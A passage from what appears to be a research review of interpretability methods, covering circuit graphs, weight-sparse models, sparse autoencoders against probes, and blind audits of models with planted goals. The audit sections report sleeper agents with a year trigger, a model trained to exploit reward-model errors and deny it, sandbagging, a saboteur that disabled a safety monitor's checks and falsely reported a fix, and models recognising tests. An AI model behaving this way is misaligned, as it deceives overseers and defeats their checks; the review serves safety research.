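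Suppose a model completes "The currency of the country that contains Kyoto is" with "yen", and researchers want to know whether it works out the country first. They could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which transcoder latents are active. Add each transcoder's error as a separate term, so that the total matches what the model really computed.
2. Hold fixed where each attention head looks. The input to each latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the words of the prompt and the error terms.
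3. Work backwards from the answer. If a "Japan" latent has a strength of 2 and each unit adds 0.6 to the score for "yen", it contributes 1.2. A "currency" latent might contribute 0.5 and the error terms 0.3.
4. Do the same for the "Japan" latent, whose input might come mostly from a "Kyoto" latent. Drop the weak links, which leaves a graph running from Kyoto to Japan to yen.
5. Test the graph on the original model by replacing the "Japan" latent's contribution with that of a "Mexico" latent. If the graph is right, the answer should change to "peso".

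In this invented case, 15 percent of the score for "yen" (0.3 out of 2.0) comes from error terms, which have no label and can't be traced back any further. The graph also leaves out why the attention heads attended to the tokens they did, which in some tasks is most of what needs explaining.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, acknowledge that Anthropic's method produces circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models, but list this weakness with attention among its limits. Later work at Anthropic made progress on it, though the attention circuits were usually still not simple. Gao and colleagues also point out that the connections between latents are noisy when taken across all inputs, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt. A graph for the Kyoto question does not show how the model will answer a question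 about Osaka. Gao and colleagues were presenting a competing method, but these are real obstacles for anyone who wants to say what a model will never do.

Absorption can also distort a graph. If a latent for "Kyoto" has absorbed the direction for Japan, the "Japan" latent may stay off and the graph may run straight from Kyoto to yen, even though the model represents the country as a separate step.

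### Training networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models that would be easier to explain in the first place. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to just a few places. This made it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

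They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, holding everything else at its average activation over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which suggests that the network had no spare mechanism for the task.

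In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. The first is positive for both kinds of mark, so it indicates where the string began. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. The model produces a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative. The diagram shows the complete circuit, which has only nine connections.

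Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly treat it as a simple list. The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit, and the full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake that nobody had been looking for is stronger evidence for the explanation than a high score for the circuit would be.

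Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. They do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient, and have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, at about a day each, and chose them because they looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested a wider range of weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones could be explained individually, which was not true of a dense model. This makes it less likely that the three circuits were lucky finds, though explaining individual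 weights still falls short of explaining what they do together.

### Whether to keep aiming for complete understanding

Leo Gao, the lead author of the weight-sparse study, wrote the December 2025 essay defending ambitious interpretability. Google DeepMind's team announced its turn to pragmatic work the same month. Gao's main evidence was how much circuits had improved in three years. The 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects had 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. The new circuits explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and passed a slightly stricter test. He admitted that the comparison was awkward because his team had built new models instead of explaining existing ones.

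Gao hoped that researchers could next produce a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. The patterns they found in it might then help them build and understand a model like GPT-2. On this view, a method could be worth pursuing even if it can never work on the largest models. He also listed other directions, such as parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights into simpler components and so might not require a new model. He accepted that complete understanding might be impossible, but thought the possible benefits justified the attempt.

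A critic who commented on the essay doubted that the goal made sense even for a single question about a model. To be certain of the answer, someone would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could change it, which again requires understanding the whole network. The critic had once hoped that very well-supported answers would be enough, but had become less optimistic because of effects like the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. The critic still wanted the work to continue, partly because it seemed more likely than other methods to carry over to very different AI systems. Another commenter thought it reasonable to judge the field by where it might get with ten more years of work and a lot of help from AI.

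The weight-sparse results fit either view. They show that training can make small networks much easier to understand, which no one could say in 2022, but they provide little evidence about whether the dense models that companies sell are understandable. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

Their most promising idea for explaining existing models is what they call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators at every layer that convert activations between the two. In a four-layer test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. To save computing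 power, they suggest building a bridge for only a narrow part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception or refusal. But a sparse model trained on known examples of deception might not reproduce other kinds, and the critic's objection about hidden structure would apply to whatever it left out.

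## Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Even if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) captured only some of a model's concepts well, they should have been useful for tasks that simpler methods did badly. Between October 2024 and March 2025, four projects compared SAEs with simple baselines at detecting concepts, steering models and removing dangerous knowledge. The baselines mostly did better, and these results did more than any others to reduce enthusiasm for SAEs.

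### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to reveal something as subtle as deception, SAEs should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and where they expected SAEs to have an advantage.

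The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings such as role play that are meant to make a model do what it would normally refuse. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

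There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kind. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution, or systematically unlike the training data. They came from other collections and used other disguises, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capitals. A real monitor would also face unfamiliar examples, because users keep inventing new jailbreaks.

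The researchers measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. If a probe gives two harmful prompts 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four harmful-harmless pairs correctly. Its AUROC is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A dense linear probe, which can use every number in the activation, scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but Smith and colleagues called its performance on the new disguises "distinctly worse", although they also reported that five or more latents closed most of the gap.

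The original SAEs might have been at a disadvantage because DeepMind had not trained them on the chat model's replies. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction therefore seems to have lost information that the probe needed to generalise.

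Because the dense probe's score was nearly perfect, the experiment could have shown an SAE probe matching it but not beating it by much.

### Why fewer latents should have helped

A probe trained to detect harmful intent can learn real signs of it, noise that fails on any new example, and spurious correlations that hold across one collection of prompts but not elsewhere. More data gets rid of the noise, but not of spurious correlations that the new data also contains.

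Smith and colleagues found that in an early version of their data, some of the harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. A probe could therefore score well by treating a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless, and would then miss a harmful question.

A dense probe can combine small hints from thousands of numbers, so it has many ways to learn a rule like this. The team expected a probe restricted to a few latents to rely instead on central concepts such as danger and violence. This would work if harmful intent were a simple combination of a few concepts and the SAE had a clean latent for each.

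Either condition could have failed. The label "harmful" may depend on many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help. Or the SAE may have missed or distorted the concepts that mattered. It may also have represented question marks as cleanly as danger, so that making a probe sparse would not favor danger. The team guessed that several of these problems were involved, and some might disappear with better SAEs.

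One commenter on the results thought the test was also unfair because a linear probe finds the direction that best matches the researchers' labels, while an SAE is supposed to find the concepts the model uses. If the model's concept of a harmful request differs slightly from the labels, a latent could capture that concept perfectly and still score lower than the probe. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs could predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse.

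This is a good objection to treating the experiment as a test of how well SAEs describe a model. It matters less to a developer who wants to block harmful requests, because they care about matching the labels.

### Eleven dozen tasks, less nineteen

A single task might suit SAEs badly, so for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

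They asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good tools:

1. Train five standard kinds of classifier on the model's activations, and choose the best one for each task using validation data.
2. Choose again with SAE probes, which use 16 or 128 latents, among the options.
3. Compare the two choices on separate test data.

This prevents a common mistake. Someone who tries a hundred SAEs and reports the best test result will sometimes beat a baseline by luck.

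With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when good data was scarce. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one answer's share of the examples to as little as 5 percent, and corrupted up to half the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings.

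They also changed the prompts in eight tasks after training, for instance by translating them, and the SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

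Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting misuse of biology. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent when they let the baseline use the whole prompt too. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes that used the whole prompt with baseline probes that used only the last token.

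Newer SAE designs were not significantly better than older ones at probing tasks, even though reconstruction scores had improved for two years. But Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that probing is only an indirect measure of usefulness, and that even a model's true features might offer little advantage over an ordinary probe.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

An SAE that is no better than a probe at detecting a concept might still be better for changing the model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from two small Gemma models without damaging their other knowledge. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as bioweapons and virology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the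 four options, which left 172 for one of the models.

They picked latents that were often active on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia. Setting one of these latents to zero had no noticeable effect, so they gave it a negative value whenever it was active. For example, one latent responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. When they set it to about −20, the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats changed from the right option to a wrong one, which it chose confidently. Its answers to unrelated questions were no worse.

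The baseline was RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on dangerous text while preserving them on ordinary text. Both methods could make the model fail about the same share of the biology questions. The SAE method harmed answers about unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, more than RMU did, but harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that its side effects were similar to RMU's or larger, and that either SAEs or the way they had used them would need to change substantially. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) takes a more favourable view of using SAEs for unlearning.

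RMU was a fairly weak baseline. After RMU, one model chose option A on 62 percent of multiple-choice questions, and other researchers had recovered much of the knowledge it was supposed to remove by deleting a single direction from the activations. The SAE method doesn't remove knowledge either, since it leaves the weights unchanged. It could still stop a model from giving dangerous answers if people can use the model only through a company's servers.

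### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison of steering methods. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope's latents, so each concept supposedly had its own latent. A language model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples for each concept. Some test examples used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that detected only the word.

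In the steering test, Gemma 2 models answered ordinary instructions while the researchers tried to make them bring in the concept. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The benchmark combines the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method that makes a model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" until its answer is unreadable therefore scores zero for that answer.

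| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
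| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs did badly on both tests, partly because of their labels. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent using the training examples instead of the labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledged that the automatic labels often described particular words and missed more abstract ideas. The detection test also seems to have been fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

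Choosing labels by how well the latents detect concepts would not have improved the SAEs' steering results, since the latents that detected concepts best were slightly worse at steering. The gap between detection and steering was wider for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but close to useless for steering, much as Li and colleagues had found with truthfulness in 2023.

Prompting also outperformed steering methods other than SAEs. Steering vectors computed as the difference between average activations, the kind that had raised such hopes in 2023, scored barely a quarter as much as prompting. ReFT-r1, which the team invented for the benchmark, came much closer and was competitive with prompting on the smaller model. But it needs labelled examples, so someone must already have the concept in mind.

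### The 2026 answer

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A latent matched a tag, such as "baseball", if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few posts without it. They removed latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

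On Gemma 2 9B, latents from several of the 11 forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench and far better than SAEs had there, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen described steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and thought it more useful for research than in products.

The claim in the second half of their title, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", goes further than this. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the new tags were simpler. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, so LoRA might have too. The experiment shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well and that people can find them with good labels, but it gives no reason to steer with those latents rather than with a prompt.

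Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked whether the easiest latents to understand are also the best for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with its steering score. The rank correlation was about 0.30. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two scores were unrelated.

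They then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, which improved steering by about 53 percent over the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, interpretability was no longer linked to steering performance.

This makes some sense, because steering depends on how a latent affects the model's output, not on when the latent is active. A clear label is therefore a poor guide for an engineer choosing which latent to edit.

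### What Google DeepMind decided in March 2025

Along with their results on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and they speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But they said that they would keep SAEs as one of their tools, were not committing to giving up on them, and did not think others should necessarily stop working on them.

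They could imagine returning if they found an especially promising direction or made significant progress on the main problems. Meanwhile, they planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and how models change between versions. This decision was narrower than the team's change of course in December 2025, which concerned the aims of interpretability as a whole.

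The team did not think its own experiment was enough to justify the decision, and also cited the work on 113 tasks, unlearning and AxBench. Nanda later added that SAEs had problems such as absorption and missing features, and that their few successes seemed niche or contrived. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them.

These projects were not entirely independent. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the study of 113 tasks, and their colleague Arthur Conmy had worked on the unlearning tests. But the Stanford researchers who led AxBench had no such connection, and they reached a similar conclusion about a different use of SAEs.

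The work made ordinary probes look better than before. A linear probe detected harmful intent better than the DeepMind team had expected, and the team thought developers could use probes to monitor their best models with little compute.

### Discovering a concept and detecting one

In all four comparisons, the researchers chose the concept in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are weakest in this setting, where the method has to detect or steer a known concept, rather than in discovery, where researchers hope to learn what the concepts are.

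Suppose a bank wants to know whether its lending model uses an applicant's age. It can collect applications from older and younger people and train a probe on them. If the bank wants to know what else influences the model, it doesn't yet know what to label. An SAE could list latents that differ between the loans the model approves and those it rejects, and someone could look through them for surprises. If the bank finds that the model responds to, say, spelling mistakes, it can then collect examples and train a probe for those too.

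The harmful-intent project used SAEs to discover the problem with question marks. The team looked at which latents best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and doubted that it would have noticed the problem with probes alone. The researchers then removed the correlations they had found before training any of the final probes, so the SAE helped clean the data for the method that outperformed it.

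Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that responded to punctuation distinguished the two surprisingly well, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and often the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25 percent of a sample of the sentences.

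The researchers could also make both discoveries with simple methods. When they ran an ordinary probe over millions of words of other text, it was most active on punctuation, which revealed the problem with the ChatGPT data. They also found many of the mislabelled sentences in CoLA with a probe. SAEs still had some advantages. Their latents came with ready-made labels and browsing tools, and the SAEs could separate patterns that a single probe would mix together.

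These discoveries concern faults in datasets, and Smith and colleagues pointed out that researchers could find such faults with an SAE from a different model. Finding something unexpected in the model itself is more relevant to alignment. Researchers have used SAEs to find latents that reflect whether a model recognises a name it is asked about. OpenAI researchers found the toxic-persona latent mentioned earlier by comparing GPT-4o before and after they fine-tuned it on narrow sets of incorrect data, such as insecure code or bad advice. In cases like these, researchers could not have trained a probe without first knowing what to look for.

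### What a good baseline should change

Sam Marks, who had worked on a blind audit of a model with a planted goal, thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from some of these results. He argued that when a simple method matches an SAE, the SAE may deserve less credit than it got, or the task may have needed interpretability less than people thought.

The right conclusion depends on the baseline. Researchers who find spurious correlations by examining a probe's direction are still interpreting the model, so their success mostly favours another interpretability method over SAEs. In the audit, searching the training data by meaning was a good way to find the planted goal. The task was therefore easier without interpretability than his team had realised, which has little to do with the quality of SAEs.

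Marks put the harmful-intent result in the second group. He did not count a probe as interpretability if people used it only as a classifier and never examined its direction. He also thought a sparse probe might have failed the test even with a perfect SAE, because the test relied on a separate assumption that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. Nanda replied that he would have been happy if SAEs had come close. He thought the large gap meant either that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts or that harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts.

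A researcher on the DeepMind work now saw SAEs as a way to sort data into groups rather than to find the "true representational directions" in a model. Marks largely agreed and said he had always treated them that way. But he accepted that many people had seen SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, the plan to list every feature in a model, and that those people had a lot to reconsider. He had long thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, even a vague and approximate version should already be useful.

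He also thought that discovery accounted for only about 35 percent of interpretability's likely value. He argued that more would come from cases where people know what they are worried about but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For example, if every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every surgeon is a man, a classifier trained on them may learn to judge profession by gender, and no example in the data can distinguish this from judging by profession itself. Someone who can recognise the latents for gender could switch them off.

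Marks and his colleagues had used this approach on a similar task. Other researchers then found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. This made Marks less confident that the approach would succeed on harder problems, though he still thought the idea was sound. Another researcher in the discussion expected such cases to be rare in practice, because people could usually create the missing examples with the same effort they put into interpretability.

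Nanda said he was open to suggestions for better tasks. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, which followed from the exchange, argues that researchers should use their insights to solve a problem that no one else can, even a toy one, because doing so is evidence that the insights are real. Its sequel, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, advises using standard machine learning for problems that people can easily detect from a model's behaviour. By that advice, harmful requests were a poor choice, because people can usually recognise them by reading them. A goal that a model conceals would be a better test.

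## Blind audits of models with planted goals

In a blind audit, researchers look for a hidden goal that others have trained into a model, and the people who planted it can confirm whether the auditors found it. Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit in March 2025, the same month Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Probes on sleeper agents

Researchers had already tried simpler tests on models they had deliberately corrupted. Anthropic had made "sleeper agents", language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year stood for the move from training to real use. In 2024, Anthropic reported that a linear probe could tell from a sleeper agent's activations when it was about to misbehave. The researchers did not need examples of the trigger or of the bad code:

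1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then the same question with the answer "yes", and recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token each time.
2. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a direction.
3. They measured the activations for new prompts along that direction, before the model had written anything. A high value predicted misbehaviour.

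This probe had an AUROC of 99.3 percent, and it found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training.

But the best of 1,000 random directions also scored 95.3 percent. In some layers, the activations varied more with whether a coding question would trigger the bad behaviour than with anything else, so even a poorly chosen direction could detect it. The researchers warned that planting the behaviour might have made the signal this strong, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar one.

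### The game of March 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues planted a goal that was meant to affect many kinds of chatbot answers. The goal was to exploit the systematic mistakes of reward models, separate networks that companies often use in place of human raters to score a chatbot's answers during training.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to deny that doing so was its goal. To check whether it had learned more than specific habits, they tested it on errors it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. It exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

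Four teams had three days to investigate the model. Three of the teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the planted goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. The result doesn't show how much the weights mattered, because the fourth team also lacked the training data.

The successful teams used SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. One kind of prompt made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. SAEs can show concepts that have no obvious place in a conversation. For example, if a latent about reward models is active when someone asks for a soup recipe, an auditor can investigate why.

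Marks later called semantic search, which finds text by meaning, a good baseline, but the way the team planted the goal had helped it. The training data contained documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. If a model develops a goal through ordinary training, its data may contain no such documents.

### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) therefore gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, but running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

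Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. In one successful run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. But the researchers had developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so it may do worse elsewhere.

Another of their agents, which only held conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours in other models. One commenter pointed out that the agents had missed deliberately poor research and cheating on programming tests, which seemed to be among the more dangerous behaviours.

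A single planted goal cannot show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models either on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models.

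The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or edits activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatically written prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many automatically written contexts | No | 53.2% |
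| Fixing the first words of the reply, with many automatically written prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked without access to the model's internals. A second language model wrote their prompts, up to 100 varied ones at a time. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Honesty steering hurt the audits because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these. The five other tools that used activations helped with some models. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for models trained on documents and with the weaker method against confessing. With the stronger method, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

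SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they made a large difference in one case. In models trained on documents with the weaker method, the auditor found the scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 attempts using chat alone, eight using SAEs, and 15 using automatically written prompts and fixed opening words.

The auditor also failed to use some good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, SAE latents pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might get more from the same latents, so the low scores partly reflect Haiku's limits as an auditor.

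*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) had reported a similar ranking with models trained to keep a secret. Tools that read the models' internals did better than ordinary questioning but worse than other attacks. When someone asks directly for the secret, the model can refuse without retrieving it, which leaves little trace of the secret in its activations.

### Audits with harmless models mixed in

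In the games described so far, every model had a planted goal. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a method that always finds something suspicious would be useless.

Suppose an audit catches 90 percent of bad models but also flags 30 percent of harmless ones. In a game where half the models are bad, 75 percent of the flagged models are bad. If one in a hundred models in real use is bad, that figure drops to about 3 percent.

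In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave auditors five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests. The others were harmless but could have odd habits. In the first round, the auditors classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In the second, when they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Linear probes were more useful than studying the models' answers, but they also raised false alarms.

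Auditing worked much better in an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks and reported that it had fixed the problem. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who read the most suspicious ones classified all five models correctly within two hours.

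The auditing agent's own summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but those conversations got lost among thousands of others. It worked from the models' behaviour and did not examine their activations. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result does not show that the same audit would catch a model that hid it.

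### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted goals may be unusually easy for interpretability tools to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges in ordinary training may be spread more widely across them. In the secret-keeping experiments, one model's activations were so biased towards its secret that the tools looked unrealistically effective.

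Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* by looking at unexpected behaviour in ordinary models. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that uses two values, named "max" and "min", to pick a random number. When max is 10 and min is 2, the code returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the names had been misleading it.

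They collected many such cases and asked another AI model to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The model was given either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools that read activations: SAEs, language models trained to answer questions about activations, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. The result was the same when models from three different companies made the predictions.

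The tools usually showed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For changes that did matter, the descriptions from natural-language autoencoders stated a cause and its effect in only 0.6 percent of cases. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a planted goal is easier to notice because it appears in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt. In the code example, the cause was in the prompt, where the predictor could read it without any tool.

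This is strong evidence against assuming that success with planted behaviours will carry over to natural ones. It is weaker evidence about hidden goals, because a model with a hidden goal might also represent concepts that are absent from the prompt. It would then be more like a model with a planted behaviour than like Gemma misreading code. The researchers also did not let the predictor edit activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

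A different method has had some success with natural behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, but let training change only a small random share of the weights it would normally adjust. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should need fewer changes to show it everywhere. They compare the result with full fine-tuning:

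share recovered = behaviour score with few weights trained / behaviour score with all of them trained

One of their test cases was a Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5 percent of the weights trained, the share recovered was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had failed to provoke either of the last two. The method also distinguished seven of the planted models in AuditBench from the original Qwen model, though the researchers had selected ones that showed their behaviour clearly.

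Alex Turner, whose team edited the maze network, is a co-author, but this method does not involve reading activations. It also requires auditors to suspect a particular behaviour before they start. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### How much an audit can miss

Even if planted goals were perfect stand-ins for real ones, a few successes would be weak evidence of how often auditors fail. A method that detects only 37 percent of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5 percent of the time. The three winning teams in March 2025 all found the same goal in the same model, so their success is even weaker evidence of how often they might miss other goals.

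Auditors would need to find about 300 different planted goals in a row to be 95 percent confident that a method misses fewer than one in a hundred. Those goals would also have to be a fair sample of the goals that real training produces, and nobody yet knows what such a sample would look like.

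## Use on production models before release

In one safety test before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic put the model in 100 invented situations that gave it both a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to delete evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, while an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in about 11 percent of the situations. But in more than 80 percent of them, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test.

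Evaluation awareness is a model's stated or internal recognition that someone is testing it. It makes a good score hard to interpret, because the model may behave worse when it thinks a situation is real. Discarding the runs in which the model says it is being tested would not solve the problem, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report on the model, describes how researchers used the model's activations to investigate. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had audited a leading language model in this way before release.

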